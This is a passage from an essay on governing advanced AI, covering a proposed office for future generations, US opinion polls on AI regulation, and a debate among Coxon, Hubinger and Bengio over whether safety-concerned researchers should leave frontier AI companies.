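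Future people cannot vote or bargain. Since 2016, Wales has had a commissioner for future generations who advises public bodies and can review their decisions but cannot overrule them. An international AI body could include a similar office, with the power to delay an irreversible step until the body had answered the office's objections. The office would have to guess what future people would want, which might be faster progress. It could more confidently defend their interest in still being able to change course.

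None of these methods gives a company the right to decide for everyone. The best available arrangement combines them, with independent estimates of the risk, decisions by elected governments, a voice for other affected countries and a fair share of the benefits. Until such an arrangement exists, national governments will have to act with incomplete authority. A temporary limit is easier for them to justify than a permanent one, because voters can reverse it.

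### What the public wants

Opinion polls show whether politicians who limit AI would be acting against the public's wishes, though polls cannot authorise a policy. Gallup, the Pew Research Center, the Future of Life Institute and NBC News have each asked Americans about a different part of the problem.

| Poll | Sample | Question, in summary | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, April–May 2025 | 3,128 US adults | Should the government keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that means fewer rules? | 80% keep the rules, 9% develop quickly |
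| Pew, June 2025 | 5,023 US adults | Does the growing use of AI in daily life make you more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both? | 50% more concerned, 10% more excited, 38% equally both |
| Future of Life Institute, September–October 2025 | 2,000 US adults | How, if at all, should superhuman AI be developed? | 64% not until it is proven safe and controllable, or never; 5% as quickly as possible |
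| NBC News, February–March 2026 | 1,000 registered voters | Do the benefits of AI outweigh the risks, or the risks the benefits? | 57% the risks, 34% the benefits |

Gallup's result is the most useful for policy, because the question mentioned that safety rules could slow development and most people still wanted them. Gallup did not ask how much delay they would accept, or whether they would feel the same if China continued. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for a ban, and its 64 per cent combines people who would never allow superhuman AI with people who would allow it once it was safe. Few people would say they want an unsafe system, so the tiny share who favour speed is more informative than the large majority who do not. Pew asked about daily life, so respondents may have been thinking of lost jobs or fake videos rather than extinction.

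Opinion also differs between countries. When Pew surveyed 25 countries in 2025, a median of 34 per cent of people were more concerned than excited about AI, and in South Korea only 16 per cent were. American polls are therefore a poor guide to what the world would accept.

All four American polls came before the attack on Hugging Face and the alarm of autumn 2026. Attention grew after that. Fortune (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon's resignation post had more than 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for a similar post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024. But a view means only that the post appeared on someone's screen, and that person may have disagreed with it or scrolled past.

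### Whether worried staff should leave

Coxon had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic, where he worked on pretraining. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". According to Stanciuc, he argued that their safety work was inadequate, though not fake, and that researchers saw the danger but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He also argued that private companies should not make this decision alone. He told Axios that he had left two months before his shares would have vested (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026), which makes it hard to dismiss his warning as an attempt to raise Anthropic's value. He urged other staff to rethink their work (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’*, 2026).

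Hubinger replied that Coxon was right about the danger. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. They largely agreed about the facts but disagreed about whether to stay.

In October, Bengio (2026) sided with Coxon in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. He admitted that he had played down the risks for years because he wanted to continue the work he loved, and asked researchers to consider whether they were doing the same. He argued that safety teams were not slowing the race enough, partly because their work sometimes conflicts with their company's aim of releasing the next model. He rejected the claim that an American company must win before China or a less moral rival does, arguing that no company or country is ready to build such systems safely.

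Bengio also conceded that there are reasons to stay, above all that staff have far more information and resources than outsiders. He has an interest in whether they leave, since he founded LawZero, a non-profit that wants to recruit people to build safer AI. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it. His interest doesn't make his argument wrong, and the funding gives departing staff a place to continue their research.

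Supporters of staying can also argue that a company might replace a careful researcher who leaves with a careless one, or with nobody. An insider can also notice a danger before it becomes public, although the OpenAI employees who complained about monitoring reportedly could not stop the tests. Someone who stays to have influence should be able to name a decision that their presence changed and decide in advance what would make them leave.

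The right choice also depends on the job. Coxon's work helped make models more capable, so his leaving took a little effort out of the race. A researcher who tests models for dangerous behaviour might remove a safeguard by leaving. Bengio's advice is therefore more persuasive for people who build models than for people who test them, unless the company uses the testers mainly to reassure the public.

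One resignation rarely changes a company's plans, but employees have much more power together. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned, and he was back within days. AI staff could use the same power for safety by pledging to stop work on any training run that independent evaluators had not approved. The pledge would take effect only once most of their colleagues had signed, so signing early would carry less risk and nobody would have to stop work alone. Employees of the other leading companies would need to make the same pledge, because otherwise it would mainly help the companies whose staff had refused.
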